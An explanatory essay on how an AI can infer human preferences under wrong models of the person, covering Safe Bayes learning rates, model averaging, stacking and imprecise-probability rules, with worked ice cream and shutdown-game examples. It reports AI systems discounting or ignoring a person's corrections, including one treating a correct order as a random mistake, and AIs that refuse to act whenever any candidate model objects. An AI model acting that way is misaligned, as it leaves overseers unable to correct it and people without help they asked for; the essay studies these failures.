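A nonparametric model lets an AI consider more possible human preferences. Safe Bayes, also on the commenter's list of "standard approaches", keeps the same hypotheses and human model but makes the AI learn more slowly from everything it observes. Peter Grünwald, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, developed it for models that are wrong in some respects but still contain a useful answer.

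### Raising the likelihood to a power

The method uses a generalized posterior, which raises the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, the learning rate:

P(θ | D, η) = P(D | θ)^η P(θ) / Σ P(D | θ′)^η P(θ′)

At η = 1 the update is ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the AI never moves from its prior. For values in between, evidence that would multiply the odds by 16 under ordinary Bayes multiplies them by 16^η, which is 4 when η is 0.5. A hundred observations at η = 0.4 move the odds as far as 40 similar ones would under ordinary Bayes.

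An example adapted from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows why giving the data less weight might be useful. Suppose a person likes vanilla and chocolate equally and asks for each half of the time. The AI considers only two hypotheses, that the person asks for chocolate 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Both are equally wrong, but each request multiplies the odds between them by four in one direction or the other. After 100 requests, there is a 37% chance that the split is 55 to 45 or more uneven, in which case the AI's odds are at least a million to one in favor of a preference the person does not have. With η = 0.2, a 55–45 split would leave the odds at only 16 to 1.

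### A simple problem that ordinary Bayes gets wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments show a worse failure, in which ordinary Bayes misses a good hypothesis that is available. In the simplest version, a computer tosses a fair coin to generate each data point. On heads, it picks x at random between −1 and 1 and sets y to zero plus some noise. On tails, it puts the point at exactly (0,0). The best prediction of y is therefore a flat line at zero.

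The learner's hypotheses are polynomial curves of degree up to 50, and its prior gives the flat line substantial weight. Its only error is assuming that the noise is equally large everywhere. The flat line is the hypothesis closest to the truth by KL divergence, so by the usual large-sample result the posterior should concentrate on it.

Ordinary Bayes favored increasingly complex curves as data arrived. With 100 points, its average curve was far from the correct line, zero, in most places. SafeBayes, Grünwald's algorithm for choosing η, selected a value of about 0.4 and predicted well. Ordinary Bayes also predicted well when the researchers trained it on the noisy points alone, so the failure came from the fifty or so points that lay exactly on the correct line.

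In a larger experiment, the learner had 50 possible predictors, of which only four mattered. Until it had about 100 observations, ordinary Bayes had about three times the squared error of the best hypothesis and underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 predictors. When the noise really was equal everywhere, the extra predictors did no harm. SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right.

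Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to produce these problems. When they added a little noise to the easy points, the same problems appeared on a smaller scale. But people are often more predictable in some situations than in others. Someone who wants the same temperature all day might adjust the heating erratically in the daytime and never touch it at midnight, because they are asleep. An AI that assumed equal noise at all hours might wrongly infer that they want the temperature to follow an elaborate daily schedule.

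### Why the posterior misses the best hypothesis

A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over its hypotheses, and the average can be more accurate than any single hypothesis. In the tea and coffee example, the AI considered the hypotheses that the person drinks tea on 90% of mornings and that they drink it on 40%. If it gave these hypotheses weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it would predict tea on 60% of mornings, which is the true rate.

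Similarly, many complex curves nearly agree at zero and differ elsewhere, so a mixture of them can make narrow predictions for the points at (0,0) and wide ones for the rest. No single curve with equal noise can do this. The mixture's better predictions at (0,0) outweigh its worse predictions for the other points, so it fits the data better than the flat line does, even though the individual curves in it fit much worse.

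The journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), calls this hypercompression, because a method that predicts data well can also compress it. General theorems guarantee that the averaged predictions of ordinary Bayes will be at least nearly as good as those of the best hypothesis, but not that the posterior favours good hypotheses.

Under the learner's own model, hypercompression on this scale should almost never happen. After about 90 observations, the mixture was ahead of the best single hypothesis by a margin that had a probability of less than one in ten trillion under that model.

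An existing theorem guarantees that the ordinary Bayesian posterior will not stay wrong forever if the number of predictors is finite. With infinitely many predictors, the theorem's conditions fail, and the experiments suggest, but do not prove, that the posterior might never recover. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved a permanent failure in a more artificial classification problem. That failure can occur even if the best hypothesis starts with a large share of the probability, so a bad prior is not the cause, unlike in Diaconis and Freedman's examples.

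A small η helps for a reason that Grünwald and van Ommen explain with an imaginary model. Call the closest hypothesis θ̃. For every other θ, multiply the true distribution of the data by

[P(y | x, θ) / P(y | x, θ̃)]^η

For θ̃, this ratio is 1, so the imaginary model contains the truth. If η is small enough, none of the new distributions adds up to more than 1, so they can serve as ordinary probabilities. Applying ordinary Bayes to this model gives exactly the generalized posterior, because the true distribution and the θ̃ term cancel out. The usual guarantees for correct models then apply, and the posterior settles on θ̃, but learning is slower by a factor of roughly 1/η.

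### How SafeBayes chooses η

The largest η that works depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows, so SafeBayes estimates it from the learner's record of predictions. In the main experiment it tried 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order:

1. It computes the generalized posterior from the observations so far.
2. It scores how well a single θ, drawn at random from that posterior, would predict the next observation. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability that θ gave to what happened, averaged over the possible draws.
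3. It adds this score to a running total and moves on to the next observation.

SafeBayes then picks the η with the lowest total, and the largest such η if there is a tie.

The method has to score single draws from the posterior rather than the averaged prediction. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two hypotheses that give the next observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69. Single draws have a loss of 0.11 or 2.30, for an average of 1.20. A posterior can therefore score well on single draws only if most of its weight is on hypotheses that predict well by themselves. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried learning η in the ordinary Bayesian way, which scores the averaged prediction. This rewards hypercompression, so the ordinary method chose values of η too close to 1 and predicted badly.

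In the supplementary material to the journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen list several limitations of SafeBayes. They had proved only under restrictive conditions that it finds a suitable η. The η it chooses depends on the order of the data, even when the order is meaningless. And if the prior gives too little weight to the neighbourhood of the best hypothesis, they write, generalized Bayes "won't help". They also suggest using SafeBayes as a diagnostic, since an η well below 1 is a sign that the model needs changing.

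### Other ways to choose η

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested SafeBayes against three other ways of choosing η. Syring and Martin's calibration method adjusts η until the posterior's 95% regions contain the best-fitting answer in about 95% of resampled data sets. Holmes and Walker's information matching sets η so that the expected information gain from the data equals that of ordinary Bayes with a correct model. Bootstrap matching, by Lyddon and colleagues, sets η so that the posterior's spread matches the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data.

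In the simplest test, the model was wrong only about the amount of noise. If an AI assumes that a person's temperature requests vary by 1 degree around their ideal when they really vary by 2, an η of (1/2)², or 0.25, corrects its confidence exactly. Harder tests separated the methods. The table shows how often their 95% regions contained the right answer when the models were most severely wrong:

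| Method | Linear regression, 100 observations | Linear regression, 400 observations | Logistic regression, 400 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 98% | 95% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 29% |
| Information matching | 80% | 81% | 23% |
| Bootstrap matching | 38% | 69% | 24% |

In the linear regressions, the noise depended on one of the predictors. All the methods for choosing η gave about equally accurate estimates, so they differed mainly in how confident they made the learner.

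The logistic regressions estimated how much a patient has to improve before they feel that a treatment has worked. The model's best-fitting value was wrong, and more data narrowed the regions from calibration around it, so they contained the right value 74% of the time with 100 patients and 24% with 400. Adjusting η alone was not enough to correct this. Wu and Martin then replaced the likelihood with a count of how many patients a given threshold misclassifies. With 400 patients, the regions from calibration then contained the right value 96% of the time, and those from SafeBayes 62%.

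Researchers are still working on how to choose η. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) proposes another method, citing Wu and Martin's comparison as evidence that none of the methods compared reliably overcomes severe misspecification. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines choosing η by checking whether the posterior's predictions resemble the data. In a standard linear model with a known amount of noise, every η does equally well on this check. If the amount of noise is unknown and the prior is a common default, the result does not depend on the data, so the choice of η is in effect fixed in advance. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) avoids the choice by keeping η at 1 and testing whether ordinary Bayes is adequate.

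Calibration also takes a lot of computation. In simulations in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026), it typically had to refit the posterior between 1,000 and 10,000 times. Tanaka's own method usually needs two fits. It compares the posterior's variance with an estimate of how much the answer would vary between data sets, and its 95% intervals generally contained the right answer close to 95% of the time. Tanaka also points out that one η may not suit every quantity. An AI might need one η to be suitably unsure of someone's favourite flavour and another for how much they would pay for it.

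### What a low learning rate does to a correction

None of these studies tested corrections, but two illustrative calculations with made-up numbers show what a low η would do to them.

In the first, the AI starts with even odds on vanilla and chocolate. It makes 20 observations, each twice as likely to come from a vanilla lover as from a chocolate lover. The person then asks for chocolate, which multiplies the odds on chocolate by 19, as in the original ice cream example.

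| | Odds on vanilla after 20 observations | Odds on vanilla after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 1,048,576 to 1 | about 55,000 to 1 |
| η = 0.2 | 16 to 1 | about 9 to 1 |

Both AIs still favour vanilla, but only the one with the low learning rate has much reason to ask which flavour the person prefers. If the right flavour is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, that AI expects to gain about 0.2 from learning the truth, which could easily justify a short question. The ordinary AI expects to gain about 0.00004.

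If the AI cannot ask, it will serve vanilla. With an even prior and two hypotheses, changing η affects only how strongly the AI favours the leading hypothesis. If the 20 observations all had the same cause, such as a housemate who buys vanilla every week, the AI should count them as one. The request would then make chocolate 9.5 times as likely as vanilla. No value of η above zero can produce this result, because η discounts the request along with the observations.

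SafeBayes would not choose 0.2 here either. If vanilla lovers produce each observation two-thirds of the time and chocolate lovers one-third, the vanilla hypothesis predicts all 20 observations better. The AI's predictions score best if it trusts that hypothesis quickly, so SafeBayes picks η = 1, even when it counts the request. Designers would have to set a lower rate by hand.

The second calculation uses the original example, where the prior odds were 999 to 1 on vanilla and ordinary Bayes gave chocolate a probability of 87% after three requests for it. With η = 0.3, each request multiplies the odds on chocolate by only 19^0.3, or about 2.4, so three requests raise the probability to only 1.4%. It now takes eight requests before chocolate is more likely than vanilla, as many as an ordinary Bayesian would need with prior odds of ten billion to one. A low learning rate reduces the overconfidence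 an AI gets from data, but it also gives corrections less weight, so a bad prior takes longer to overcome.

Giving the data less weight also leaves the AI with the same closest hypothesis, which may be wrong. After a hundred mornings of tea and coffee, η = 0.2 would cut the odds on coffee from 10 billion to 1 down to about 100 to 1, but the AI would still conclude that this tea-drinker prefers coffee.

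The learning rate η makes no difference to an AI with the false theory about embarrassed vanilla lovers, because each request multiplies its odds by 1, and 1 raised to the power η is still 1. The AI predicts the requests equally well at every η, so SafeBayes breaks the tie by choosing η = 1 and gives no sign that anything is wrong.

### Giving corrections their own weight

Designers could apply a low learning rate to ordinary observations and a higher one to explicit corrections. In the first calculation, a rate of 0.2 for the observations and 1 for the request would leave odds of 16 to 19, making a taste for chocolate slightly more likely, at 54%. In the second, the three requests would count in full and bring the probability of chocolate back to 87%.

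Some systems already weight individual pieces of evidence, as the assistant CORE does with each remark from its user. The robot arm that inferred β from each push did something similar, but it gave the least weight to the pushes it could not explain, which may be the most important corrections.

Giving corrections a separate weight requires the AI to recognise them, which is easy for a shutdown command but harder for a remark such as "I had chocolate yesterday and it was lovely". It also requires the AI to understand corrections better than it understands other behaviour. That is plausible if its main error is to count repeated observations as independent, but not if it has a false theory about what people say. Giving orders more weight would not have changed what Carey's faulty AI believed, because it treated a correct order as a random mistake.

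People also make mistakes when they correct an AI. If the 20 observations in the first calculation were sound and independent, the person almost certainly prefers vanilla, yet the AI would switch to chocolate if the person misspoke once. Giving every request full weight would also ignore the chance that the person is repeating one mistake.

The existing methods offer little help in choosing the weight. With SafeBayes, designers choose η by how well the AI predicts behaviour, and with calibration, by how often the posterior's regions contain the model's own best-fitting answer. Neither method tests whether that answer is what the person wants. To test a weight for corrections, designers would need cases where they already know what the person meant. Bobu and colleagues created such cases by telling participants which feature of the robot's movement to correct.

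## Averaging over many candidate models of the person

Neither nonparametric models nor safe Bayes can help an AI that is certain that people who prefer vanilla ask for chocolate because they are embarrassed. The remaining "standard approach" on the commenter's list is to have the AI consider many models. It could then give some probability to the embarrassment theory and some to the possibility that people mean what they say.

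### How the averaging works

Bayesian model averaging treats the choice of model as one more unknown. If the candidate human models are M₁, M₂ and so on, the AI's probability for the preferences θ is:

P(θ | D) = Σ P(θ | D, Mₖ) P(Mₖ | D)

The AI works out what the evidence implies about θ under each model, then averages the answers. Each model's weight again comes from Bayes' rule:

P(Mₖ | D) ∝ P(D | Mₖ) P(Mₖ)

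Suppose someone keeps setting out for a salad bar and ending up in the doughnut shop next door. If they are rational, they probably like doughnuts better. If they are short-sighted, they may value the salad more but give in when they smell the doughnuts. Or they may prefer doughnuts but hide it, setting out for the salad bar only because their colleagues are watching. An AI that averages over these three models doesn't have to commit to any one of them.

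The weights also depend on how vague each model's prior is. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a quantity that the data place between −1 and 1. Widening the spread of its prior from 10 to 100 hardly affects the estimate, but divides the model's weight by about ten. If designers don't know how strong a bias is and so allow for almost any strength, the AI is slower to infer that the bias exists.

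### Inferring biases along with preferences

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built an AI that considers several possible models of a person. In some, the person weighs the present and future equally. In others, the person overvalues immediate rewards, and either doesn't foresee this or takes a longer route to avoid temptation. In any of them, the person may also have false beliefs, such as that a closed noodle shop is open.

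In one test, a simulated person ate at a doughnut shop on two trips and at a vegetarian café on one. The AI gave a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, since someone who prefers the café might still give in to temptation when passing the doughnut shop. An AI without candidate models of short-sighted people inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat part of the record as noise. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain similar walks, they also rated explanations about temptation highest.

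The candidate models don't have to be exact. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. An AI that modelled these people as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Chan and colleagues also found evidence that an AI that models the right type of bias, but with the wrong strength, does better than one that assumes noisy rationality. A correctly modelled bias can also help reveal what a person wants. In their driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted one starts to overtake only if they do.

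Designers may not know which biases to include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, then used it to infer what they wanted. The table shows how much of the possible reward an AI earned by acting on these inferences, averaged over 12 kinds of people:

| How the AI modelled the person | Share of possible reward |
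|---|---|
| Learned from tasks where it already knew what they wanted | 89.5% |
| Started from a rational planner and adjusted it | 86.4% |
| Assumed they were noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Assumed they were perfectly rational | 67.0% |

All four versions used a neural network that only approximates planning. For a perfectly rational person, using an exact calculation instead raised the share from about 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended an approach between learning everything and assuming particular biases.

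Averaging over several models doesn't always help. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 102 people steer a character past a virtual robot. They told each person whether the robot would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed spot or chase them. From people's movements, an AI identified the right expectation 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But averaging over all four expectations did not predict where people were going significantly better than assuming everyone expected the robot to stand still, because people's destinations became obvious as they approached them.

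In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) inferred the preferences of language models playing games about shared resources. They also estimated flaws in the language models' decision-making, such as planning only one step ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random. Accounting for these flaws predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did. The inferred preferences broadly matched what Abels and colleagues had told the language models to value.

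*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most of this work assumes a person's way of choosing stays the same. Someone who is still learning a task may therefore fit none of the candidate models.

### Sincere or embarrassed?

In the ice cream example, suppose an AI gives a weight of 0.95 to the theory that people ask for chocolate 95% of the time whatever they like. It gives the other 0.05 to a sincere model, in which chocolate lovers ask for chocolate 95% of the time and vanilla lovers 5% of the time. The person asks for chocolate:

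| Probability of chocolate at the start | After one request | After endless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.105% | 0.105% |

The requests are evidence about taste only under the sincere model, which has little weight, and they reduce that weight further. An AI that expects the person to prefer vanilla also expects a sincere person to ask for vanilla, so each request for chocolate is evidence that the person is not sincere. In the second row, the sincere model's weight falls from 5% to 0.3% after one request and eventually to 0.005%.

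Even with equal starting weights, endless requests would raise the probability of chocolate from 0.1% to only 0.2%. They would make chocolate the more likely taste only if the embarrassment theory started with a weight below about 0.1%.

The AI therefore cannot tell from requests alone which model is right. As before, three private helpings of chocolate would persuade it that the person prefers chocolate. But it would still not know whether the embarrassment theory was true, because both models predict that a chocolate lover will ask for chocolate.

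To test the embarrassment theory, the AI has to find out what vanilla lovers ask for. Suppose it assumes one model fits everybody and observes other people who choose vanilla in private. Each one who also asks for vanilla multiplies the odds on the sincere model by 19. After four of them, the embarrassment theory has a weight of about one in 7,000. A run of requests for chocolate can raise the theory's probability from 0.1% to 87%.

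### When every candidate is wrong

In this example, one of the two models was right, which statisticians call the M-closed case. Modeling a person is usually an M-open case, where none of the candidates is right and nobody can write down the true model.

In the M-open case, where none of the candidate models is true, averaging puts all its weight on the model closest to the truth by KL divergence as data accumulate, as Yao and colleagues explain. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth, 2024) traces this to the assumption that exactly one of the models produced all the data. Someone who is sensible in the morning and short-sighted in the evening breaks that assumption. If an AI considers only two models of this person, one always sensible and the other always short-sighted, it will eventually settle on one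 of them.

Which model wins can depend on chance. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy, in which one version had a probability of 99%. They resampled the data to make 1,000 similar datasets. In 35% of these, one version had a probability above 99%, but the winners included five different versions. They found the same problem in a brain-imaging study of how people process speech. The original data made it seem certain that sound entered the network through one region, but some resampled datasets made another region seem just as certain.

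Oelrich and colleagues found that overconfidence in linear regression is most likely when the models describe the data in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways the others are not, and when they underestimate how much the data vary. A short list of models, such as a rational person, a short-sighted one and a secretive one, could easily meet all three conditions. An AI using that list might be almost certain after one month that someone is short-sighted, and almost certain after a similar month that they are hiding something. A continuous range of models, such as one covering every degree of short-sightedness, should reduce the problem.

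### Weighting models by how well they predict

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined prediction as accurate as possible. The weights wₖ cannot be negative, must add up to 1, and maximise:

(1/n) Σᵢ log [Σₖ wₖ P(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)]

Here yᵢ is one observation and y₋ᵢ is all the others. Each model learns from the other observations and then predicts the one left out.

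In the tea and coffee example, averaging gives odds of nearly ten billion to one in favor of the coffee-drinker model after a hundred typical mornings. Stacking gives the tea-drinker model a weight of 0.4 and the coffee-drinker model 0.6, the mixture that matches how often the person really drinks tea.

Reichelt and colleagues explain that an averaging weight is the probability that a model produced all the data, while a stacking weight estimates the probability that it will produce the next observation. The 60% weight is therefore not the probability that the person prefers coffee. An AI that misread it that way would still favour coffee, but before ordering the year's supply, worth +10 or −10, it would calculate that asking would gain 4, compared with about a billionth for the AI that averaged.

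*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies stacking to models written by a language model. Given a description of the problem, the language model wrote 250 candidate programs to predict US counties' annual losses from natural disasters. The researchers discarded duplicates and programs that didn't work, fitted the rest to 20 counties and tested them on 10 others.

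| Disaster | Largest weight with averaging | Main weights with stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 |
| Wildfires | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 |

The two methods predicted about equally well. For hurricanes, stacking used three models, none of which was the one averaging had picked. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that the stacking weights may not reflect the true uncertainty, and that the result depends on the quality and variety of the models the language model writes. A language model could presumably also write candidate models of a person, including some that designers would not think of.

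Stacking would leave the two models in the ice cream example nearly tied. From any nine of the ten requests for chocolate, the sincere model can learn that the person likes chocolate, so it predicts the remaining request as well as the embarrassment theory does. This removes the sincere model's penalty for initially expecting vanilla, but almost any weights then score equally well. With equal weights, the AI would assign a probability of about 50% to the person wanting chocolate and have a good reason to investigate. Bhide and colleagues' version penalises weights that differ from the averaging weights, so in a tie the AI would go back to ignoring the requests.

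### Better predictions with worse preferences

Averaging and stacking both reward good predictions, which can come from the wrong preferences, as with the smoker. Shah and colleagues' experiments contain another example. One version of their AI learned the planner and the preferences together without first assuming that the person was roughly rational. The table compares it with two others when the simulated person was perfectly rational:

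| Method | Actions predicted correctly in new grids | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned planner, starting from rationality | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planning calculation | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted least accurately was the most useful for serving the person. Accuracy is a harsh measure here because several actions are often equally good, and a method can lose points for picking a different one. But a designer who chose between these methods by accuracy would have chosen one that was nearly useless for serving the person.

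With real people, researchers usually can't check the inferred preferences. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined models that share one reward but plan different numbers of steps ahead, in a mixture that depends on the situation. The combined model correctly predicted 65% of the actions of 52 people crossing a simulated road, compared with 55% for a standard method. For 47 people driving on a simulated highway, it correctly predicted 72%, compared with 63% for the standard method.

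The inferred rewards changed much less. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, close to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. The rewards may be similar because both methods found what people wanted or because both missed it in the same way. A program that imitated the participants without inferring any reward predicted their actions better than either method.

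Better human models often help, as Hong and colleagues found in their simulations, but those models were getting closer to how the person actually chooses. An AI that adjusts its human model and its estimate of the person's preferences together may improve its predictions by making both less accurate.

### Acting only where the models agree

An AI could also keep several models without giving them weights. This idea comes from imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions when there is no good basis for choosing one. The AI would then take an action only if the action is better than some safe default under every model in the set.

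After three requests for chocolate, the embarrassment theory still implies a 0.1% probability that the person prefers chocolate, while the sincere model implies 87%. If the right flavour is worth 1, the wrong one −1 and no ice cream 0, neither flavour beats serving nothing under both models. An AI that averaged over the models would bring vanilla, but one that acts only when both models favour the action would serve nothing. Letting the person serve themselves would resolve this, but asking again would not, because the AI would discount the answer under the embarrassment theory.

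The same rule would work in Carey's shutdown game if the set contained both the correct formula and the one with the sign error. When the person orders the safe path, only one of the formulas scores the risky path higher, so the AI takes the safe path by default. When the person orders the risky path, both formulas score it higher. The AI obeys in both cases, and the designers don't have to decide how likely a sign error is.

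People's preferences may also be incomplete. Someone may be unable to compare a job abroad with staying near their family, which is different from finding them equally good. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if such a person has to choose anyway, they will look irrational to the AI, because they may choose differently each time. The AI would then have less reason to trust their later corrections. If the person could answer "I can't compare them", the AI would not have to treat their indecision as error.

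A larger set of models makes the AI more cautious but less useful. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, replacing the correct model of a person's beliefs with a broader one that covers it leaves at least as much ambiguity about what they want. Suppose the AI asks before acting whenever any model in its set objects, and each model wrongly objects to 5% of good actions, independently of the others. With 20 models, the AI could take only 36% of good actions without asking. With 100 models, it could take only 0.6%. Waiting for an answer can also be unsafe, for example when the AI is driving a car in moving traffic.

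A single absurd model could stop the AI from ever acting. If the set includes Armstrong and Mindermann's model of a person who acts against their own preferences, every action that helps under the sensible model does harm under the reversed one. The designers would have to exclude the reversed model by assumption or let the AI ignore any model whose weight becomes tiny. The second option could make the AI ignore the correct model. In the ice cream example, the sincere model's weight fell to 0.005% even though the person was telling the truth.
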